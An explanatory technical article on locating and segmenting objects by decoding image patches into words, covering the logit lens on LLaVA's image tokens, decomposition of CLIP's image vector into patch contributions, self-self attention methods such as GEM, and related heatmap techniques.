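# Locating and segmenting objects by decoding image patches into words

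## What it means to decode an image patch into a word

Decoding an image patch into a word means taking the vector that a neural network computes for one small square of a picture and measuring how strongly it matches a word, such as "cat". Doing this for every square gives a decoded heatmap, with one value per square. Researchers use these heatmaps to find objects. They can also turn a heatmap into a segmentation mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object, by keeping only the squares above some threshold. The networks were trained to match pictures with captions or to answer questions about pictures, not to draw masks, so researchers call this zero-shot segmentation, although they may have looked at a few masks to choose the threshold.

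A common test case is LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. It scales the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. Each patch has its own vector inside the model, called an image token. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) computed the probability of an object's name for each image token and arranged the probabilities on the same grid. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the probability of "cat" tends to be high over the cat and low over the sofa, and one can compute it before the model writes any words.

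### Patches, layers and heads

The image encoder in these models is a vision transformer. As *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes, it multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The encoder also uses one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't belong to any patch and ends up summarizing the whole image.

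A stack of layers then works on these vectors. A layer does not replace a vector; it computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a$ is the update from attention and $f$ the update from a small network that treats each position separately. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The last vector is thus the first one plus everything the layers added, so one can take it apart and look at the pieces. And because every layer writes into the same sum, a vector from the middle of the stack has the same format as one from the end.

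Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes weights over the other positions, forms a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. In an image encoder, every patch can receive information from every other patch. A vector that started as a square of fur soon holds information about the ears, the sofa and the room. This is presumably why it can come to match "cat", since 14 by 14 pixels of fur rarely identify an animal. The mixing also means that a token does not necessarily represent what is at its position. Neo and colleagues show a picture of apples in which number words, possibly a count of the apples, appear at background tokens.

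### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on images with captions. Training pulls each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch, using the cosine of the angle between two vectors to measure their similarity. This places images and text in a shared space, where one can compare any picture with any phrase. To classify a photograph, one encodes phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's.

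A vision-language model (VLM) here means a model with three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA takes its encoder from CLIP. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, whose connector is a single trained matrix that converts each patch vector into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and switched to the 336-pixel encoder. The language model receives the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence. It is the largest part, with more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

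Unlike the image encoder, the language model has a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. When the image comes before the question, as in Neo and colleagues' account of LLaVA, the image tokens can't draw on the question, so the heatmap for "cat" is the same whatever the user asks.

### The logit lens, and why it should not obviously work on images

A language model ends in an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary token is a word or a piece of one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model chooses its next token from these. The logit lens, a technique from 2020 that began with the text-only model GPT-2, applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer:

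$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^l)$$

Implementations usually apply the model's final normalization step first. The output approximates the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers.

For text, there is a reasonable explanation of why this gives readable results. The model is trained to predict the next token from the final vector at each position. Each layer adds to the same sum and moves it gradually toward that prediction, so a vector from a middle layer is a rough version of the final one.

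This explanation doesn't cover image tokens. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA, they computed the loss only on the answer tokens. An image position has no correct next word, and training never checks the prediction made there. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, point out that the training signal reaches image tokens only indirectly, through the attention layers, and gives the model no incentive to keep a patch's content at that patch's token. Image tokens also don't start out as words. According to earlier work that Neo and colleagues cite, the connector's outputs are meaningless when decoded directly through the vocabulary.

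Neo and colleagues tried the logit lens on LLaVA-1.5 and called it surprising that it worked. They used 170 images with fairly large objects from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the tokens over the object had its class name as their top word. The best layer was late, on average 25.7 out of 33. Some tokens decoded to something more specific than the object. For example, the top words over a patterned sweater included "swe", "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross". In a similar LLaVA example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens over a plate are uninformative in the early layers and decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on.

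The 23.7% share counts only the tokens where the right word came first. A heatmap can still segment a cat when "cat" doesn't come first, because "cat" only has to be more probable on the cat than elsewhere, even if its probability is low everywhere. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) applied a modified logit lens to the newer model Qwen3-VL-2B and looked for a small orange in a photograph. The probability of "orange" was highest on the orange, where it reached only 0.05.

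LLaVA seems to be a favourable case. With the same procedure, Neo and colleagues got 6.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that the maps are often poor on Qwen2.5-VL. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge decide whether any of the top five words fitted the patch and its surroundings. With the logit lens, the judge found a fitting word for 24% of image tokens, averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they studied. That average includes early layers, where the logit lens does badly in most models.

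Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, provide evidence that the effect does not come from adjusting the language model to images, even though LLaVA's second training stage updates the language model. They left GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, unchanged and trained only a connector of 50 million parameters. On a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens still began to decode the dog's patches as "dog" in the middle layers. They also trained a linear classifier on the connector's output to tell object from background. It reached an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. Over the same layers, the average image token became more similar to the average text token, with the cosine between them rising from 0.02 to 0.46 at layer 12 and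 0.91 at the end.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the concept comes from the vision side and that the language model's layers translate it into the model's vocabulary. This is consistent with Neo and colleagues' results for the late layers, but it doesn't explain why layers trained only on text would translate patches at all. Neo and colleagues suggest that transformers build their predictions by promoting words in vocabulary space, and that this process may carry over to inputs that are not words.

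### Two kinds of heatmap

CLIP has no vocabulary to decode into, so heatmaps from CLIP rely on the space that its image and text vectors share. CLIP's final image vector is a sum, and Gandelsman and colleagues isolate the part that each patch adds directly through the attention layers, without passing through later layers. They call this part a direct contribution. It is in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so one can measure how far it points toward the vector for "An image of a cat". Jiang and colleagues work inside the language model of a VLM, and score each image token by the highest probability that the logit lens gives a chosen word in any layer.

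A CLIP heatmap can be queried with a whole phrase, which CLIP's text encoder takes as input, but a logit lens heatmap can be queried only with single tokens from the model's vocabulary. A longer name may be split into several tokens, whose probabilities must then be combined. Jiang and colleagues use the maximum in one experiment and the mean in another.

More fundamentally, the two kinds of values measure different things. The CLIP values are shares of the model's actual output. Leaving aside effects that pass through later layers, they account for how the image vector came to resemble the phrase. The logit lens values describe a prediction the model never makes, at a position where it never generates text. A high value for "cat" is evidence that information about a cat is present at that token, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information in its answer.

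A CLIP heatmap, however, gives no information about the language model. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that CLIP similarity maps are external to the VLM and stay fixed once the encoder has finished. To find out what information is available to LLaVA's language model, one has to look inside that model.

### What the method requires

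The first requirement is access to the model's weights and its activations, the vectors it computes for a particular image. Open models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL provide both. A model available only through a chat window returns only text, so its image patches can't be decoded this way.

The user also has to supply a word, and the choice of word affects which objects are found. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-VL-2B, "phone" matched both a mobile phone and a landline phone in one picture. The Chinese word 手机 (mobile phone) matched only the mobile, and 电话, mostly a word for landlines, matched only the landline. For their measurements, they used only names that are a single vocabulary token, which in the Qwen3 models covers 56 of COCO's 80 categories.

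Finally, the image tokens must keep their place in the image. LLaVA's connector converts each patch vector separately, so token 30 still belongs to the sixth patch of the second row. *VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) relies on the same correspondence in LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Some models merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token, which makes the grid coarser but preserves the layout. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 encode an image both as high-resolution tiles and as a small thumbnail, so He and colleagues had to combine two grids.

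InstructBLIP (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), the other VLM that Jiang and colleagues studied, lacks this correspondence, so its vectors can't be placed back on an image grid. It connects the image encoder to the language model through a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors. Each query gathers information from the whole image by attention, and the language model receives one vector per query. *BLIP-2* (2023), from which InstructBLIP takes the design, uses 32 queries. These queries don't seem to specialize in single regions. *Slot-VLM* (2024) plots where BLIP-2's queries draw their information for two images, and a single query focuses on different regions in different attention heads.

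Jiang and colleagues therefore located objects with LLaVA only. They did apply the logit lens to InstructBLIP, but to judge whether an object the model had mentioned was really in the picture, using the word's highest probability over all image tokens and layers. In both models, this worked better than using the probability with which the model had written the word. So a vector can decode to the right word without corresponding to a particular place in the image.

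### Models that output boxes or masks

Many systems locate objects because their developers trained them to. Some VLMs write the coordinates of a bounding box as text, and others have an extra module that produces a mask. Decoding a heatmap requires no such output, and the plain logit lens needs no further training. LLaVA-1.5 did have some training related to location, though. Its training data include Visual Genome and RefCOCO, sets of questions about image regions, which its developers added partly because they improve the model's ability to localize details. But the training has no target at the image tokens themselves.

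One can also get boxes from a heatmap. He and colleagues decode each grid cell into words, group neighbouring cells that match a noun in the question, and draw a box around them, so every box can be traced to particular cells and their decoded words. They then feed the enlarged crop back to the model. They use a small trained translator to make early layers readable and leave the VLM unchanged. On V\*Bench, a test with small targets in high-resolution images, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 73.3% to 81.7%.

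When a model instead writes a box as text, the coordinates do not show which image tokens they came from. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki go further and argue that a VLM can write correct coordinates for a gray cat without identifying which image tokens contain it. That is probably too strong, since correct coordinates for an arbitrary photograph have to come from the image tokens in some way.

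## Making a heatmap from a CLIP image encoder

To make a heatmap from CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues write its image vector as a sum and group the terms by patch. They then compare each patch's share of the vector with a text vector.

### Writing the image vector as a sum

The image vector comes from the class token. After the last layer $L$, the encoder multiplies the class token's vector by a learned matrix $P$, which converts it to the space shared with text. Because the class token's vector is a running sum of updates, the image vector is a sum too:

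$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^l$$

Here $z_0^0$ is the starting vector, which is the same for every image. The term $a^l$ is the update from attention in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the update from that layer's MLP, a small network applied to each position separately.

The attention updates break down further, because attention is itself a weighted sum over heads and positions:

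$$a^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

The vector $z_i^{l-1}$ is what position $i$ holds when it enters layer $l$. Position 0 is the class token and positions 1 to $N$ are the patches. The number $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $i$ when it updates the class token, and the weights of one head add up to 1. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ converts the vector at that position into the information the head writes. Each term, moved into the shared space, is

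$$c_{i,l,h} = P\, \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

ViT-L-14, a CLIP encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads, yields 98,688 of these vectors for a picture with 256 patches. Adding up the vectors that share a position gives one vector per patch, and the inner product with the text vector of a description $t$ gives the patch's score:

$$c_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad s_i(t) = \langle c_i,\, M_{\text{text}}(t) \rangle$$

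A patch scores high for "cat" when the class token attends strongly to it and the information it contributes points toward the text vector. A patch of cat fur scores near zero if the class token barely attends to it.

The image encoder has to run only once per image. After that, each new word requires one pass through the text encoder and one inner product per patch.

### Which terms matter

The patch vectors leave out the MLP updates and the class token's attention to itself. To find out how much this loses, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation. They replaced a term with its average over many images, which removed any information specific to the picture, and measured how well CLIP still classified photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes.

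Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% on ViT-L-14. The smaller ViT-B-16 lost 3.2 points and the larger ViT-H-14 lost 1.7. When the researchers also replaced the class token's attention to itself, ViT-L-14 still reached 73.87%. They could replace all but the last four attention layers without much change, but replacing those four as well reduced accuracy drastically, so they concentrated on those four.

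The MLPs are still important to the encoder because they change the patch vectors that later attention layers take as input, and the ablation doesn't remove this indirect effect. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how MLP neurons act through the later attention heads and found large effects just before the last attention layers.

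### Layer normalization

The sum above skips a step. Many versions of CLIP normalize the class token's vector before multiplying it by $P$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the entries of $x$ itself, so one can't normalize each term separately and add up the results. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore run the encoder first and record $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With these values fixed for that image, normalization multiplies $x$ by one constant vector and adds another. They absorb the multiplication into $P$ and divide the added constant equally among all the terms $c_{i,l,h}$. Every patch gets the same share, so the constant shifts the whole heatmap up or down without changing its pattern.

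A second normalization acts on the input of every attention layer. It only requires putting the normalized $z_i^{l-1}$ into the formula.

The decomposition therefore describes exactly how one image vector was computed. It does not predict what the vector would be if a patch were missing, because removing a patch would change the recorded $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and the attention weights.

### Subtracting the average class

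Raw scores contain a part that has little to do with the word. The text vectors of "An image of a cat" and "An image of a bus" have a lot in common, so a patch can score well for both, and for every other class too. Gandelsman and colleagues compute a heatmap for each of the ImageNet class descriptions, average these heatmaps, and subtract the average from the heatmap for the class they want. Because the inner product is linear, this is the same as subtracting the average text vector $\bar{t}$ first:

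$$s_i(t) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_i(t_k) = \langle c_i,\; M_{\text{text}}(t) - \bar{t}\, \rangle$$

Suppose a picture has four patches, which score 0.30, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.06 for "An image of a cat". If the average map is 0.10 everywhere, subtracting it leaves 0.20, 0.12, 0.02 and −0.04. Compared with an average class, the first two patches favor "cat", the third is close to neutral, and the fourth counts slightly against it. The raw scores add up to 0.70, which is 0.30 more than the average class's 0.40, and the corrected scores show which patches that difference comes from.

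In this example, the order of the patches stays the same and only the zero point moves. Real average maps vary from patch to patch, so the order can change too. If the averages were 0.25, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, the corrected scores would be 0.05, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. The second patch would then score highest, because the first had the highest raw score only by scoring high for everything.

The same subtraction works with two descriptions. The heatmap for one minus the heatmap for the other shows which regions make the image more similar to the first text than to the second.

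On a set of ImageNet photographs with human-drawn masks, these heatmaps segmented better than the attention maps and gradient-based heatmaps that Gandelsman and colleagues compared them with.

### Why not compare the final patch tokens with the text?

The encoder's last layer also outputs a vector for every patch. Multiplying these vectors by $P$ and comparing them directly with the text vector is simpler, but works badly. Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues show in *Grounding Everything* (2024) that the text vector is often closer to the background than to the object. They scored the resulting masks by mIoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes. On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with masks for 20 kinds of object, the final patch tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16 reached only 10.4%.

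CLIP's training gives no reason to expect the last layer's patch vectors to match any text. The loss depends only on the class token, and no later layer uses those patch vectors.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, traced where in the last layer the match gets lost. They used COCO photographs with a known box around each object and ran two tests. In one, they averaged the patch vectors inside the box and checked whether the right category name was the most similar. In the other, they checked whether the patch most similar to the object's name lay inside the box. The results for ViT-B/16 were:

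| Vector compared with the text | Right category for the box | Top patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Patch vector entering the last layer | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Attention update alone | 35.7% | 48.9% |
| Patch vector plus attention update | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| Final patch token, after the MLP | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| Patch's contribution to the class token | 43.1% | 65.7% |

The attention update at a patch matches text fairly well, but most of the match disappears when the encoder adds the update to the patch's existing vector. That vector built up over all the earlier layers, in directions that training never had to align with text, and it probably dominates the sum. The MLP does less harm. Replacing its output with the average over all patches left the results about the same, at 10.6% and 18.1%.

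In an earlier explanation, Bousselham and colleagues say that MaskCLIP, a 2022 method, avoids the inversion by removing the last layer's MLP. But MaskCLIP also leaves out the old patch vector, because it reads only the last attention layer's value vectors, the information each position offers to the others. According to Liu and colleagues' measurements, leaving out the old patch vector matters more than removing the MLP.

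The last row of the table is the quantity from Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition, restricted to the last layer. It is the best of the five at pointing to an object, which is easier than segmenting one. When Liu and colleagues used it to assign every patch to its best-matching class, it averaged 25.6% mIoU over five datasets, more than double the 11.9% from the final patch tokens but slightly below the 26.3% from the value vectors. The class token's attention seems to help more with finding an object's most informative patch than with labeling the other patches.

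### Self-self attention

Most current methods for segmenting images with an unmodified CLIP share information between similar patches before comparing them with text. Bousselham and colleagues call their version the Grounding Everything Module (GEM).

In ordinary attention, the weight between two patches depends on how well a query vector from one matches a key vector from the other. Queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so a patch doesn't necessarily draw most on the patches that resemble it. Self-self attention uses one matrix on both sides. If $x$ contains the patch vectors of a layer, $W$ is the layer's query, key or value matrix, and $p$ is $xW$ with every row scaled to length 1, the output is

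$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p\,p^{T}}{\tau}\right) V$$

where $V$ contains the value vectors and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how widely each patch averages. Two patches now exchange a lot of information when their projections are similar. A patch of the cat's flank draws on the rest of the cat, and all of the cat's patches move toward a common average. Bousselham and colleagues compare this to clustering. In a simulation with 20 random vectors, repeated rounds of self-self attention gathered the vectors into a few groups, and a higher temperature or more rounds produced fewer and larger ones.

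GEM first applies one such round to $p$ itself. It then computes $O$ with each of the three matrices and averages the results. These computations form a second pathway beside the original encoder. This pathway has no MLPs and adds up the outputs of several layers. GEM compares the pathway's final patch vectors with the text. It sets the temperature from the average length of the patch vectors, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

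The change from ordinary to self-self attention accounts for most of the gain. On PASCAL VOC, using the value matrix alone raised mIoU from 10.4% to 41.9%, and the query and key matrices each gave about 44%. Scaling, temperature and averaging the three brought it to 45.1%, and the best configuration reached 46.2%. A larger encoder, ViT-L/14, did not help, scoring 44.6%. Coarser patches lowered the score to 40.5% with ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide.

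Some errors are related to the wording of the prompt. For "Human body", GEM marked the body of a car along with the person, and for "Vehicle registration plate" it marked the whole car. "License plate" gave a better result. Bousselham and colleagues attribute these errors to the text encoder. If they are right, any heatmap that relies on CLIP's text vectors would have this problem.

TraceCLIP combines self-self attention with the contributions to the class token. It first uses the contributions to give each patch a provisional class and a confidence. It then treats the grid as a graph in which neighbouring patches are farther apart if they confidently belong to different classes. The longer the shortest path between two patches, the less information they share in the self-self attention that follows. On the five datasets, query-query attention alone scored 37.5% and the full method 39.8%,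 so the contributions help, but averaging over similar patches helps much more.

GEM produces better masks, but it is less useful for explaining CLIP's behaviour. The patch decomposition divides up CLIP's actual output, whereas the GEM pathway is an additional computation that CLIP's output doesn't depend on. A GEM heatmap can show that the encoder's vectors contain enough information to outline the cat, but not that the cat's outline influenced the image vector.

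### Heatmaps from single heads and neurons

Leaving out the sum over heads gives a heatmap for each head, $\langle c_{i,l,h}, M_{\text{text}}(t) \rangle$, which shows where in the image that head's output matches a description $t$. The descriptions have to suit the head, and Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan to find them.

TextSpan starts with a head's outputs for many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions, written mostly by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that direction from both the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. In ViT-L-14, the top descriptions for one head in layer 22 are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so the head seems to specialize in shapes. Other heads respond mainly to colours, to numbers of objects or to places. Sixty descriptions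 per head capture most of what the late heads contribute. Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the parts of the head outputs along these descriptions and replaced the rest of the image vector with its average across images. ImageNet accuracy was then 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

The heatmaps can be used to check these labels. For one head that specializes in locations, the strongest description of one photograph was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it showed the Eiffel Tower. Not every head has such a clear role, and some may work only in combination with others.

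The TextSpan algorithm labels heads and isn't used to make the patch heatmap, but the results table in Gandelsman and colleagues' paper on neurons lists the patch heatmap as "TextSpan", and later papers do the same. *ConceptAttention* (2025) compares its segmentations with "TextSpan using a CLIP backbone", and the "TextSpan" row in *RefAM* (2025) repeats the patch heatmap's ImageNet scores, including its mIoU of 54.50%. In a table of segmentation results, "TextSpan" almost certainly means the sum over layers and heads described above.

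The paper on neurons introduces another kind of heatmap. Each MLP neuron has one activation value at every patch, so its activations form a map. To segment a class, Gandelsman and colleagues choose the 200 neurons whose effect on the image vector lines up best with the class name, average their maps, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. They observe that the patch decomposition tends to highlight the distinctive parts of an object, while the neuron maps cover more of the whole. This may be because the class token draws mainly on the parts that identify an object, while a neuron's activation doesn't depend on the class token's attention. Single neurons are less reliable because many respond to unrelated things, such as one that pushes the image vector toward both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

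### Encoders other than CLIP

DINO and DeiT are also vision transformers, but they have no text encoder, so there are no text embeddings to compare their patch contributions with. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) solves this in two steps.

The first step is to compute the contributions with a program called RepDecompose. It starts from the final vector and works backwards through the recorded computation, splitting the vector at each linear operation and stopping at nonlinear ones. This avoids the laborious work of deriving a separate formula for each architecture, such as Swin or MaxViT, that restricts attention to windows or merges patches along the way.

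The second step, CompAlign, translates the contributions into CLIP's space. It trains a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component $i$, such as an attention head, so that the translated contributions add up to a vector pointing in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{T} f_i - I \rVert_F$$

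The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch some directions and shrink others, which might make a head that responds mainly to shape look like a texture head after translation. Training requires images but no labels. To make a heatmap, one splits a component's contribution by token, translates each part, and takes its inner product with a CLIP text vector.

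On DeiT, the heatmaps fall on the regions that the text describes, and for four encoders the masks were better than those from Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by gradients. But the translation is imperfect. DeiT has its own ImageNet classifier, so the class names that best describe a component can be compared before and after translation. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten names matched exactly, compared with 8% when a single map was used for all components.

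The advice to use the last four layers does not apply to all of these encoders. When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed layers from the end, CLIP and DINOv2 lost their ImageNet accuracy within a few layers. The accuracy of encoders trained on ImageNet, including DeiT, DINO and Swin, fell more slowly and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were gone. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore analysed 10 layers of DeiT and 20 of MaxViT.

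### CLIP models built on a ResNet

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, instead of a vision transformer. A ResNet also adds updates to a running sum, but it sets negative values to zero after each addition, so its output is no longer a sum of the layers' contributions. Only the end of the network can be split into a sum of contributions, where a single attention layer pools the last convolutional block's output grid into one vector, using the average of all positions as its class token.

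Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split the output of this layer by position, by head and by neuron, where a neuron is one channel of the last convolutional block. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ at position $i$ is

$$r_i^{n,h} = a_i^h\, z_i^n\, W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

where $a_i^h$ is the attention weight, $z_i^n$ the neuron's activation, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron. Each pair of a neuron and a head writes in nearly the same direction for every image. Replacing the contributions of all pairs with their projections onto one fixed direction each left accuracy on ImageNet at 70.7%, whereas the same replacement for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. This makes it possible to describe a pair by a single vector and rank all pairs by their similarity to a class name.

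For segmentation, Bu and Gandelsman select the $k$ pairs most similar to the class name. For each pair, they multiply two maps position by position: the neuron's activation map $Z^n$, and the map $L^h$ of how well the head's contribution at each position matches the class name. They then add up the products:

$$\hat{L} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} Z^{n_r} \circ L^{h_r}$$

In an example picture of a dog and a cat, the neuron maps for "dog" also highlight the cat, while the head maps give the dog negative values. Multiplying the two kinds of map reduces both errors.

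Bu and Gandelsman tested the method on PASCAL Context, which has masks for 59 classes covering most of each scene. With the ResNet model RN50x16, it reached an mIoU of 26.2%, against 22.8% for MaskCLIP. The head maps, which are the ResNet counterpart of the patch decomposition, scored 24.7% alone, and adding the neuron maps, which scored 16.5% alone, raised this by 1.5 points. The best setting used 20,000 pairs, and using only the 100 most similar pairs lowered the score to 20.0%. Bu and Gandelsman found it surprising that more pairs helped even though the individual maps get noisier further down the ranking.

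Self-self attention works well in vision transformers but scored only 22.2% with the ResNet. SC-CLIP, the best method listed for a vision transformer, relies on it and reaches 40.1% on the same dataset. Part of that gap probably comes from the ResNet's coarser grid, since the ResNet reduces an image by a factor of 32 in each direction and ViT-B/16 by a factor of 16.

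## Making a heatmap from the image tokens of a vision-language model

Jiang and colleagues make their heatmaps inside LLaVA's language model, with the logit lens.

### The procedure

The procedure starts by running LLaVA-1.5 as usual on a photograph and storing the vector of each image token after each layer. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, so 576 image tokens give 18,432 vectors.

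The unembedding matrix then turns each vector into logits, one for each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaVA's vocabulary. If $z_i^l(v)$ is the logit of vocabulary token $v$ at image token $i$ after layer $l$, the softmax gives the word $w$ the probability

$$p_i^l(w) = \frac{\exp z_i^l(w)}{\sum_{v} \exp z_i^l(v)}, \qquad z_i^l = W_U\, h_i^l$$

and the heatmap value of the image token is its highest probability in any layer:

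$$H_i(w) = \max_{1 \le l \le L}\; p_i^l(w)$$

Putting the 576 values back in their positions on the 24 by 24 grid gives a heatmap, which can be stretched to the size of the photograph and laid over it.

Making a heatmap for another word doesn't require running the model again. For each vector, the softmax denominator is the same for every word, so once the program has computed it, a heatmap for "sofa" requires only the logits for "sofa". Storing every probability would be wasteful, because 18,432 vectors with 32,000 probabilities each come to about 590 million numbers.

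Jiang and colleagues' written formula leaves out the final normalization step. Before LLaVA's language model applies its unembedding matrix, it divides the final vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Without the division, a vector that is twice as long produces logits that are twice as large, and the softmax gives even more of the probability to the top word. Image tokens vary in length, and *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* notes that a few very long ones can dominate the heatmap even if their direction has little to do with the word. This objection is strongest when an implementation skips the normalization, since dividing by the root mean square removes differences in overall length.

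### How words compete

The table illustrates how the softmax behaves with a toy vocabulary of four words. It lists the logits for three image tokens and the resulting probability of "cat".

| Image token | "cat" | "dog" | "the" | "grass" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.84 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.03 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |

For token A, the exponentials of the logits are 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 176.9, so the probability of "cat" is 148.4 divided by 176.9, or 0.84. Token B lies on the lawn and mostly matches "grass". Token C has the same logit for "cat" as token A, but its logit for "the" is much higher, so "the" gets 95% of the probability. On the heatmap, C would look almost like the lawn, although its vector matches "cat" as well as A's does.

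Taking the logarithm separates the two influences:

$$\log p_i^l(w) = z_i^l(w) - \log \sum_v \exp z_i^l(v)$$

The first term measures how well the image token matches the chosen word. The second depends only on the image token. It is 5.18 for A and 8.06 for C, and this difference alone explains the drop from 0.84 to 0.05.

Function words such as "the" compete with object words in real models. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) decoded image tokens in layers 26 to 28 of a VLM's language model and often got commas, "a" or "in". *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a LLaVA-1.5 example with a photograph of a bear on a log, where "in" is the top word at more patches than "bear" is.

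Words with related meanings also compete for probability. *Angular Supervision* gives the example that raising the probability of "cat" may lower that of "kitten", even though both describe the animal. Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to classify patches into COCO's categories, and the results varied widely between categories. They suspect that patches showing people decode to "skier", "girl" or "doctor", which leaves little probability for "person", whereas a banana or a toothbrush usually has the same name in the model and in COCO. The model may therefore have recognized people even where the heatmap for "person" is weak.

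### Probability, raw logit or rank

One way to avoid the competition is to plot the raw logit. Tokens A and C would then get the same value, 5. But a raw logit doesn't show how well the token matches other words. An image token with logits of 9, 12, 6 and 4 would have a higher "cat" logit than any other token, even though it matches "dog" better and its probability of "cat" is only 0.05.

The word's rank is a compromise. In the toy example, "cat" ranks first at token A, third at B and second at C. A function word with a very large logit moves "cat" down only one place. Ranks also remain informative when all the probabilities are tiny. *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in LLaVA the names of objects in the picture rank around 11th among the 32,000 vocabulary tokens, where a word's probability may be very low, while the names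 of absent objects rank in the hundreds or thousands.

*PatchLens* (2026) mentions that people plot entropy with the logit lens, besides probability and rank. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary rather than how likely a particular word is, so it can't locate a particular object, such as a cat.

*Encoded but Unused* used photographs in which people had marked the objects to compare how well ranks and probabilities distinguish a named object's region from the rest of the picture. A score based on Jiang and colleagues' maximum probability reached an AUC of 0.53 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.58 on Qwen2.5-VL, barely above chance. A score based on ranks reached 0.90 and 0.81.

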